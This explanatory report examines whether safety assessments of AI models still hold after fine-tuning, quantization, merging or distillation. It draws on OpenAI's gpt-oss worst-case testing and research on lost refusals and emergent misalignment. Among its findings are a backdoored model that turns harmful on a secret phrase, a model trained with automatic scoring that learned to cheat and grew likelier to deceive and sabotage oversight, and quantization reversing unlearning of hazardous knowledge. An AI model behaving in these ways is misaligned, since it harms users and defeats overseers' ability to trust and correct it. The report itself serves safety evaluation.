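# When a modified AI model needs its own risk assessment

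## What modifying a model means, and what it would be to inherit an assessment

Developers of the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could do serious harm, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Many publish the results with a judgment about the risk. But the tests cover only one version of a model, and that version is usually modified afterward. Its developer trains it further, other companies adapt it to their own work, and volunteers shrink it to run on a laptop. Somebody then has to decide how far the published assessment still applies.

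Suppose a company downloads gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released for anyone to use and change. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model does not reach "High" capability, a level in OpenAI's safety framework, in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The company trains the model further on pharmaceutical lab reports, compresses the result to save on hardware, and sells access to it. A customer asks whether OpenAI's finding applies to the product. If the company says yes without repeating the tests, it inherits the assessment, which means it relies on the original model's results and risk judgment for a modified one.

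Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, wrongly relied on an assessment of one version of a model when it deployed another. It had taken DeepSeek-R1-70B, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and trained it further to remove political censorship, and its own benchmark found no censorship in the new model. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) then compared a copy that stored each of the model's numbers in 16 bits with a compressed copy that used 8. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, none of which the 16-bit copy refused. Perplexity's public service behaved like the 8-bit copy, and an engineer there confirmed that this was because the company had evaluated the uncompressed version and deployed the compressed one. Perplexity had fixed this by April 8, 2025. The case concerns censorship and is not direct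 evidence about weapons or hacking, but anyone who tests one version and ships another could miss a change in the same way.

### Weights, training stages and checkpoints

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each node in a neural network acts on the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, the initial stage, the developer feeds the network a huge amount of text and other data for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the base model into one that answers questions, writes code and declines certain requests.

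Developers save the weights at intervals during training. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint (some developers say "snapshot"), and strictly speaking, a test result applies only to the checkpoint that was tested.

A company may train another company's model in several stages before releasing it as its own product, and it can be hard to say at which stage it became a different model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its coding model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, which it chose after internal evaluations. Cursor first continued the pre-training on data made up mainly of code. It did most of this on sequences of 32,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), then extended the length to 256,000. Next, it trained the model briefly on specific coding tasks, and then used a large amount of reinforcement learning that updated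 every weight. Cursor also trained some extra layers to make the finished model faster, starting from a checkpoint in the middle of the continued pre-training.

### Ways of changing the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data. Full fine-tuning may adjust every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small added set, called an adapter. Suppose a layer's weights form a matrix W with d rows and d columns. LoRA learns a matrix B (d rows, r columns) and a matrix A (r rows, d columns), and the model computes with W + BA in place of W. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, the layer has about 16.8 million original weights and the adapter has about 131,000, less than one percent of that number. An adapter can be distributed as a small separate file, so users may receive a modified model as the original plus a patch.

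In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of imitating example answers. A scoring procedure rewards the good attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever earned the reward. The score can come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Side effects are common enough that developers watch for them. Cursor, for example, noticed its model starting to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments, and the company adds further rewards when such habits appear.

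Distillation trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", which is usually larger. DeepSeek used its R1 model, which has 671 billion weights, to train a student that started as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion. Llama supplied the student's starting weights and R1 supplied much of its behaviour, so it isn't obvious which model's assessment the student would inherit. Because a student need not share any weights with its teacher, "modified model" has to include new models trained on the original's outputs as well as altered copies of the original.

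Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4. Most weights change slightly because they are rounded to the nearest value the lower precision allows. Pruning saves memory and computation by deleting weights or whole parts of the network that seem to contribute little.

Unlearning is meant to remove something from a model, such as detailed knowledge about pathogens, without affecting its other abilities. The usual method is further training that steers the model away from the unwanted material.

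Merging combines the weights of two or more models. The simplest method averages each weight across the models, and it works best when they have the same architecture and were derived from the same earlier model. A simple merge needs no training, so someone who has downloaded two assessed models can make a third that nobody has assessed on modest hardware.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

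Much can change around a model while its weights stay the same. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), lists such changes, including better prompts, tools, software that lets a model act in several steps, and different ways of sampling its answers (drawing many and keeping the best, for example). All of these can raise performance on some tasks. They are changes to the AI system, the product that wraps one or more models in an interface, filters and other software. ChatGPT is a system in this sense, and GPT-5 is one of the models OpenAI has used in it.

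Usage varies. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) counts adding such software as a way of modifying a model, on a par with fine-tuning. Other cases are borderline. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that when a chatbot remembers its user's preferences, only the input has changed, because the system places the remembered facts in front of the same weights. The same study lists prefix tuning as fine-tuning, although the developer leaves the base weights frozen and trains extra vectors that the network reads alongside its input.

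In the narrower usage, a modification changes the weights or adds trained ones. This definition is practical because anyone who has the files for both models can check whether a modification was made. But changes to what surrounds the model, such as its tools, can still add risk. If the testers gave a model no tools, their results are weak evidence of what it can do with them, even when every weight is the same.

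### How FLOP measure the size of a training run

People often measure the size of a modification by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Totals are usually written as powers of ten. 10²³ is a 1 followed by 23 zeros, and 10²⁵ is a hundred times as large.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the standard estimate for language models:

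C ≈ 6 × N × T

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of active weights and T the number of training tokens. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, all of them active, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Then C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴. If another company fine-tunes all the model's weights on 100 million tokens, a fairly large private dataset, that takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/150,000 of the original training compute.

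The EU's AI Act ties duties to such numbers. According to the CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model that can generate text, audio, images or video generally counts as a general-purpose AI model above 10²³ FLOP. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, it may count as posing systemic risk, which brings further duties. The model in the example falls between the two thresholds, and the fine-tuning does not noticeably change its position.

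In this formula, N counts only the weights a model uses for each token, which in many recent models are only part of the total. Kimi K2.5, for example, has 1.04 trillion weights, but only 32 billion are active. Reinforcement learning also takes more compute per token than plain training, because the model first has to generate its attempts and, in the setup that *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes, a reference copy then reads them. Each of these passes adds about 2 × N × T by the usual convention, which brings the total to roughly 10 × N × T.

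Compute also measures the effort put into a modification rather than its effect. In every example in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), fine-tuning took less than 10 percent of the training compute, yet it could change capabilities significantly, especially on narrow tasks.

### What an assessment contains

A full risk assessment has several parts, which differ in how easily a modification upsets them.

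Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as troubleshoot a virology protocol or break into a practice network. A model that refuses to answer will score badly however much it knows, so developers often run these tests on a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse.

Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise, such as whether it deceives its user or goes beyond its instructions. Ability and tendency can differ widely. DeepSeek-R1 would refuse a question about Tiananmen Square, but it described the protests in detail when Rager and colleagues started its reasoning with the words "I know that".

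Safeguard tests check whether protective measures still work when people try to bypass them. Some measures, such as refusal training, change the model's weights, while others, such as input and output filters, run on the developer's servers.

An assessment also includes a judgment by someone in authority about what the test results mean. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and drew the conclusion about "High" capability.

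Any of these can fail while the others hold. The pharmaceutical company's training might make the model refuse less often without improving its knowledge of cybersecurity. The safeguard results would then no longer be valid, but a cyber capability score from a version that never refused would be about as accurate as before. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a model's propensities, and therefore its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same. Williams and colleagues note that a well-meaning developer can raise risk by accident, either by improving capabilities or by weakening safety features. A safeguard result can also stop applying without any modification, because someone who downloads the weights doesn't get the server-side filters.

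The judgment can also rest on facts outside the model, which may change. OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss-120b would advance what openly available models can do in biology, and found that on most evaluations another open model already scored at or near its level. That comparison becomes outdated as other developers release models. Inheriting a judgment requires only that repeating the tests would lead to the same conclusion, even if some scores change. A model that scored far below the danger threshold can therefore change more than one just below it before it needs a new judgment.

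An assessment can also cover some modifications in advance. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI acted as an attacker would, fine-tuning the model to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and in cybersecurity, and based the "High" finding on those versions too. The pharmaceutical company is therefore better placed than most, because the assessment it wants to inherit already allows for hostile fine-tuning. It is less clear how much other fine-tuning the assessment covers, since OpenAI tested two domains with the training methods it had in 2025, and someone may since have found better ones. A general, guaranteed limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour would be much more useful, but Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that provides one and doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

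### Three separate questions

People who argue about modified models often treat three questions as one: whether the earlier results still hold for the new version, whether the new version is legally a new model, and who must do any required testing.

Only evidence about the two versions can show whether the results still hold, but whether a version is legally new depends on a definition, so the two answers can differ. The European Commission's guidelines, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge summarises them, generally presume a significant change once a modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Quantization uses almost none, so a case like Perplexity's would fall far below that threshold, even though the test result was clearly no longer true. Conversely, a very long run of extra training in a new language might make a model legally new without changing its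 score on a hacking test.

Who does the assessment depends partly on who is able to. Williams and colleagues note that a downstream developer, who modifies someone else's model, knows what it changed but may lack the access or information to judge the risk. The upstream developer, who built the original, knows the model but cannot foresee every change others will make. Duties placed directly on downstream developers, such as testing for new dangerous capabilities, would apply to a large and varied group, from individuals to big corporations, and could discourage useful work. Williams and colleagues expect that rules on upstream developers will be necessary, and would place duties on downstream developers only where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. When a developer modifies its own model, this division of knowledge disappears, but the other two questions remain.

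Pacchiardi and colleagues say that there is no objective and meaningful point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. They compare the problem to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace every plank. Their study proposes ways to measure how far behaviour has shifted, but leaves the threshold to policymakers. That seems right, and it means that the threshold should depend on its purpose. An official who has to decide which companies must file documents may want a threshold based on compute. The pharmaceutical company wants to repeat OpenAI's finding to its customers, so it needs to know whether testing its own version would produce the same finding, and the answer may differ between biology and cybersecurity.

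## Which test results survive fine-tuning and further training

The pharmaceutical company hopes to reuse existing findings about what gpt-oss-120b can do, how it tends to behave and which requests it refuses. Training the model on lab reports could change any of the three. Refusals change most easily, and researchers have known since 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken them even when nobody intends it to.

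### Refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 prohibited uses such as malware and fraud, and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open model, before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

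The training data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent after one pass through Alpaca, and from 4.5 to 23.9 percent after Dolly. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent with Alpaca and from 0.6 to 12.1 percent with Dolly. The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Openly harmful training data raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate much further, to about 90 percent, but the Alpaca and Dolly results matter more for a company that only wants a better product.

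The training objective helps to explain this. Fine-tuning looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that makes the example answers as probable as possible, which means making this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is the user's message in example i, sᵢ is the system prompt and aᵢ is the answer the model should learn. The sum penalises a change that makes the model refuse less only if some of the examples are refusals. Qi and colleagues tried adding refusals to Alpaca. The best mixture they tested lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8 to 19.7 percent, still well above the 5.5 percent measured before fine-tuning.

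Another possible cause is the fine-tuning process itself, whatever the data contain. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, separated the two causes by having Llama-3.2-1B answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions and then training it on its own answers. The model ended up much less harmful than when it was trained on the datasets' original answers. New content therefore seems to cause most of the increase in harmfulness, and private lab reports probably differ more from a chatbot's usual answers than Alpaca does.

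The main experiment in the same study covered two small models, two datasets and five random seeds, which fix chance details of training such as the order of the examples. Fraser and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests. Harmfulness rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the increase depended partly on the seed. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, one version of Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73 percent of the requests, while another that differed only in its seed complied with 82 percent. A developer who fine-tunes and tests only once can't tell whether the result is unusually high or low for that model and dataset.

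### When harmless training makes little difference

Some of the same researchers, at the National Research Council of Canada, later got more mixed results in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). They argue that earlier studies chose their training settings rather arbitrarily. They instead chose the version that did best on the task it was trained for, as a practitioner would. They trained four small models with LoRA on tasks with checkable answers, then asked 1,840 harmful questions from several benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of answers flagged as unsafe by Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for classifying content as safe or unsafe.

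| Model | Before | After school maths | After science problems | After yes/no reading questions | After multiple-choice science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 17.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 5.2 | 48.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 35.8 |

The rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in five, but some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. With 1,840 questions, a rate near 7 percent has a sampling error of about 1.2 points either way, so Qwen-3-8B's move from 6.8 to 7.0 percent is not evidence of change.

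The two highest figures are misleading for another reason. Models trained on multiple-choice questions had learned to reply with a single letter, and often did so when asked something harmful. Llama Guard flagged many of these replies as unsafe, even though a single letter doesn't help anyone commit a crime. The yes/no column may have a similar problem. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring whether answers are coherent as well as safe.

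The choice of benchmark can reverse the conclusion. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on questions from BeaverTails, another collection. The Canadian studies' results also differ on longer training. Fraser and colleagues saw harmfulness stay high or keep rising over five passes through the data, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues generally saw it rise at first and then fall, and don't know why it fell.

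Medical models are the best-studied kind of specialist model, and the results for them conflict too. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, such as an order to ignore an emergency alarm. Seven of the medical models committed fewer violations than their counterparts. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the medical model families came from Llama, and the Llama models in the study had an average violation rate of about 81 percent. Many of the original models therefore refused few harmful instructions even before medical training, which left little room for that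 training to reduce refusals.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests medical safety in Japanese conversations, with higher scores meaning safer responses. Qwen3-8B scored 5.60, and a medical model fine-tuned from it scored 4.50. The drop was larger for the 32-billion-weight version, from 6.40 to 4.85.

These results don't settle what happens to a model fine-tuned on legal documents or for a new language. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested only in English and say that the effects could differ in other languages. Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always weaken refusals, but nobody can yet predict from the dataset whether it will, so the developer has to test.

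This test is fairly inexpensive to run. It needs the two models and a set of public prompts, so the developer who did the fine-tuning can run it without knowing how the original was trained. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents software for auditing and repairing such changes, describes that developer as best placed to run it. Comparing both versions with the same prompts, settings and judge avoids most of the problems above, especially if the developer uses more than one benchmark and reads some of the answers.

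A repair also needs testing, because it changes the model again. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts the trained weights to preserve refusals. In its safest setting, it cut harmful answers from a maths-trained Llama-3.1-8B from 6.9 to 2.5 percent, but maths accuracy fell from 68 to 50 percent. It made Qwen-3-8B trained on science problems slightly less safe.

A good score is weaker evidence when the modified model comes from someone untrustworthy. Qi and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a harmfulness rate of 4.2 percent on their ordinary prompts. The rate rose to 63.3 percent when they added a secret phrase to the same prompts.

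### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Tests of refusal cover only direct requests for harmful help, so they could miss a change in behaviour that Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on data that are bad in one narrow way makes a model worse in many ways.

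A real effect can appear in only a small share of answers. When Betley and colleagues used the same recipe on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model, 4.7 percent of coherent answers were misaligned. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports 6.6 percent in a rerun (95 percent confidence interval 4.3 to 10.1). The two figures are consistent, and the misaligned answers again covered many subjects.

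Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and looked for it in eight fields other than coding, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each field, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to every question. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked them 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

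Fine-tuning on each set of wrong answers produced misalignment, but fine-tuning on correct answers to the same questions did not, so neither the subject nor fine-tuning itself can explain the difference. One model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to catch when checking the data by eye, did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones.

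Later work found much higher rates in some models. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95 percent of the time before fine-tuning. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40 percent of the time. The training data and grading differed from those used for Qwen, so the higher rate doesn't show that OLMo is several times more vulnerable. The rate also varied widely among the 44 test questions and was generally highest on those about safety and harm, so the result of a short test could depend heavily on which questions it included.

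Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment without giving the model bad text to copy, by using reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), other researchers have seen the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and a single LoRA adapter with r = 1 was enough to cause it. For the earlier example of a layer with d = 4,096, such an adapter has only 8,192 weights. Even a very small change to the weights can therefore alter a model's behaviour.

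The evidence on ordinary commercial fine-tuning is more reassuring. When Wang and colleagues trained on data written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the resulting model was somewhat incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. When they mixed correct and incorrect answers, the result depended on the proportion that were wrong. A model they trained on real coding tasks learned to cheat the scoring. It did not become broadly malicious, but it became more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on mostly accurate lab reports therefore has little reason to expect it to become malicious, but a company that trains an agent with automatic scoring should test specifically for deception.

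*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* notes that an affected model can still refuse direct harmful requests while answering open-ended questions badly. A passing score on refusals would therefore not rule out misalignment, and refusals and open-ended answers need separate tests.

Examining a model's internal activity may give an earlier warning than testing its answers. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into many features, to compare models before and after fine-tuning. A feature they call "toxic persona" became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced the problem, so it seems to be part of the cause. The feature sometimes became more active before misalignment showed in the models' answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*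 (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the original model's internal activity on a test question could help predict how well aligned the answer would be after narrow fine-tuning. If that holds up, a developer could learn something about a modification before making it. Both methods are still research tools, and developers still need to test the finished model.

Misalignment can also disappear quickly. After Wang and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples removed all the measured misalignment. This suggests that such misalignment can be repaired easily, but it also makes a propensity result weak evidence about a checkpoint several rounds of training later, even if each round was small.

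### Capabilities

Fine-tuning usually aims to raise capability, so gains are expected. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning generally improves performance on medical tasks. In experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, accuracy on the trained task rose in all 16 cases, and Qwen-3-8B went from 24 to 78 percent on science problems.

Some of these gains may not reflect new knowledge. Before training, Llama-3.2-1B scored 19 percent on multiple-choice questions that mostly had four options, which is worse than guessing. It probably often failed to answer in the required format, which fine-tuning then taught it. Similarly, if the original model scored badly on a test of dangerous capability because it refused, misunderstood the format or lacked a tool, a little training could raise the score a lot.

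A lower test score after narrow fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model has become less dangerous. A model that has learned to reply with single letters would do badly on a test that asks it to explain a laboratory procedure, but it might still have the knowledge and be able to explain the procedure after seeing a few examples or getting some more training.

None of these studies measured whether fine-tuning makes a model more useful for building weapons or breaking into networks. OpenAI measured this for gpt-oss-120b before releasing it.

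### Testing other people's changes in advance

Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot test every version that others make. OpenAI therefore modified gpt-oss as an attacker might and tested the resulting versions. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made them.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" describes tests that imitate a technically expert group with good training infrastructure, some relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The group is assumed to be unable to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but able to do a lot of further training on an existing one.

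They then used OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods to make several versions. One refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on general benchmarks. They gave another extra training in biology with a web browser, and trained a third on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

The comparison models were three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level in both fields, so a version of gpt-oss that did worse than o3 would presumably be below that level too. The conclusion about gpt-oss therefore relies partly on OpenAI's earlier assessment of o3.

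In biology, the training made a clear difference. On one set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the human expert baseline. The trained version fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse than o3 on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

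Training for cybersecurity had hardly any effect. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried having the model imitate successful attempts and having it choose among several possible next steps. Neither method raised scores by more than four percentage points. They estimate that the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set.

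Most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and training the model to use the browser. In cybersecurity, the original model never refused on these tests, and browsing seldom helped. Most of its failures there were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively on that kind of skill. This suggests that fine-tuning adds most where the original test left something out. An assessment that uses a non-refusing version with good tools should remain more accurate after later fine-tuning than one that tests only the released product.

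### What a worst-case test can't show

Let M be all the versions a particular modifier could make, and let C(m) be the dangerous capability of version m. The developer wants to know the largest value of C(m) in M. What it measures is C(m₁), the capability of the most dangerous version it managed to make, and

C(m₁) ≤ max C(m), for m in M.

If C(m₁) is above the danger threshold, at least one dangerous version of the model exists. If it is below, the developer has shown only that its own attempt to produce one failed, and how reassuring that is depends on how good the attempt was.

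OpenAI's attempt was serious, and several methods gave similar cybersecurity results, which is some evidence that it came fairly close to what was possible then. But Wallace and colleagues name several ways it could have fallen short. Their training sets were fairly small and covered the skills incompletely. For instance, they included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The software around the model was basic, and other researchers have had better results by dividing work among several agents. Reinforcement learning may also be better at bringing out knowledge a model already has than at adding new knowledge, so more pre-training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out might have worked better.

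OpenAI did not reduce the biology data for o4-mini as it did for gpt-oss, yet o4-mini did no better than gpt-oss on the biology tests once OpenAI had trained it not to refuse. This is some evidence that an attacker would not quickly gain much by restoring the missing documents, though nobody tried this in the study.

The study does not cover better-resourced modifiers. A government or rival AI company might have a larger budget, expert data that OpenAI lacked, or the ability to do much more pre-training. Published weights also remain available while training methods improve, so this kind of finding becomes less reliable over time even if nobody changes the model.

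Wallace and colleagues gave the other open models no malicious training, so their comparison probably underestimates how dangerous those models could become and makes gpt-oss look worse than it should. They also warn that comparing each release only with earlier ones could let small increases in risk add up to a dangerous level without any single release seeming to matter. They tested a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss instead of the exact one OpenAI released, so the study itself relies on test results carrying over between slightly different versions of a model.

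The pharmaceutical company can reasonably rely on the existing cybersecurity finding, since lab reports contain nothing about hacking and even determined training did little to improve the model's hacking ability. The biology finding is harder to carry over because, although OpenAI's training was far more hostile than anything the company plans, private lab reports could be just the kind of expert data that OpenAI didn't have. The company should repeat the biology tests unless it can show that the reports contain nothing relevant to making or handling pathogens. It also needs to test refusals and general behaviour, since findings about the model's worst-case capabilities don't show how the company's version responds to ordinary users.

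### Which tests to repeat

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose that the original provider should test the base model with standard benchmarks, and whoever adapts it should test the new version in its intended use. They also recommend keeping a copy of the base model to check whether a harmful answer comes from the original or from the changes. This division of work is sensible, but testing only the intended use would miss emergent misalignment, which appears on questions unrelated to the fine-tuning.

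How much the second tester has to do depends on the training. The table applies if the original capability tests used a version of the model that did not refuse requests and had suitable tools, and if the scores were well below the danger threshold. If the scores were close to the threshold, the developer should repeat the tests. The row on continued pre-training is a precaution, because none of the experiments above tested it.

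| Further training | Results that usually carry over | Results to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Short fine-tuning on harmless general data | Dangerous-capability findings | Refusals; a brief check of general behaviour |
| Fine-tuning on accurate data from a sensitive field, such as biology or computer security | Capability findings in unrelated fields | Capability in that field; refusals; a brief check of general behaviour |
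| Fine-tuning on unchecked advice or code that may contain many errors | Capability findings in unrelated fields | Behaviour on a wide range of open-ended questions; refusals |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with tools or automatic scoring | Capability findings in fields far from the tasks, if the training was short | Capability with the new tools; deception and sabotage of oversight; refusals |
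| Training that removes refusals | Capability findings from a version that already did not refuse | All safeguard tests; general behaviour |
| Long continued pre-training on new material | Little, without new evidence | Capability, propensity and safeguards |
| Fine-tuning of a model whose developer has already tested worst-case versions | Capability findings in the fields tested, for modifiers with no better data, methods or budget than the developer assumed | Fields the developer did not test; refusals; general behaviour |

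## Which test results survive quantization, pruning, merging and distillation

The pharmaceutical company plans to compress gpt-oss-120b after fine-tuning it. Average scores on knowledge tests mostly carry over when a model is compressed or when two assessed models are merged. Refusal results often don't, and results can change drastically if a developer has tried to remove dangerous knowledge by unlearning. These changes can occur even though compression teaches a model nothing new and merging only combines existing weights.

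### How rounding can undo a safety edit

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest value on a grid. If the grid has steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.42 becomes 0.4. Suppose the developer had first used unlearning to make the model forget something, and this moved the weight to 0.43. Quantization would still round it to 0.4, the same value it would have had without the unlearning.

The size of the step depends on the number of bits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give this formula:

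Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Δ is the step, max|w| is the largest absolute weight in the group, and N is the number of bits. If the largest absolute weight is 0.8, the step is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. At 8 bits, 0.42 rounds to 0.41875 and 0.43 rounds to 0.43125, so the edit survives.

Some small edits survive at 4 bits too. A weight that moves from 0.445 to 0.455 crosses the halfway point between 0.4 and 0.5, so rounding turns an edit of 0.01 into one of 0.1. If the weights are spread evenly between the grid values, about one in ten edits of 0.01 will cross a halfway point. This makes it hard to predict from the arithmetic alone how much of an edit's effect will remain.

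Zhang and colleagues took models that knew a set of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels and tried to make them forget the text. One method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse, making the correct continuation less likely. Another, negative preference optimization, treats the text as an example of answers to avoid. They used each method alone and with each of two additions that protect the model's other knowledge, for six variants in all.

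At full precision, models trained with the four unlearning variants that protected other knowledge retained on average 21 percent of what they were meant to forget. At 4 bits, they retained 83 percent, while at 8 bits they behaved much as at full precision. After unlearning, one model scored 13.0 on reproducing the novels word for word at full precision, 12.4 at 8 bits and 75.6 at 4 bits. The model that had never unlearned anything scored 85.3 at 4 bits, so 4-bit compression had undone most of the unlearning. On the news articles, two more careful rounding methods, AWQ and GPTQ, gave nearly the same results as simple rounding.

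Used alone, gradient ascent kept the text forgotten at 4 bits, but the model also scored zero on the material it was supposed to remember. Developers avoid such damage by making small edits, which rounding can remove. Zhang and colleagues tried larger edits to only the most relevant parts of the network. In one case this kept the novels forgotten at 4 bits, but the full-precision model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

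*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) applied six existing unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-3-8B, then quantized the results to 4 bits. It tested the models on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The effect of quantization on scores ranged from a drop of about 3 points to a rise of 13. In the worst case, unlearning had cut Qwen's score on the cyber questions from 53.7 percent to 27.0 percent, which is close to guessing. Quantization raised it to 40.3 percent, restoring about half of the lost score.

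In many of the other cases the score hardly changed, though a stable score was not always a good result. One method cut Llama's biology score from 76 to 25 percent, and the score stayed there when the model was quantized to 4 bits. But the method had damaged the whole model, since Llama's score on a general knowledge test also fell from 60 to about 30 percent.

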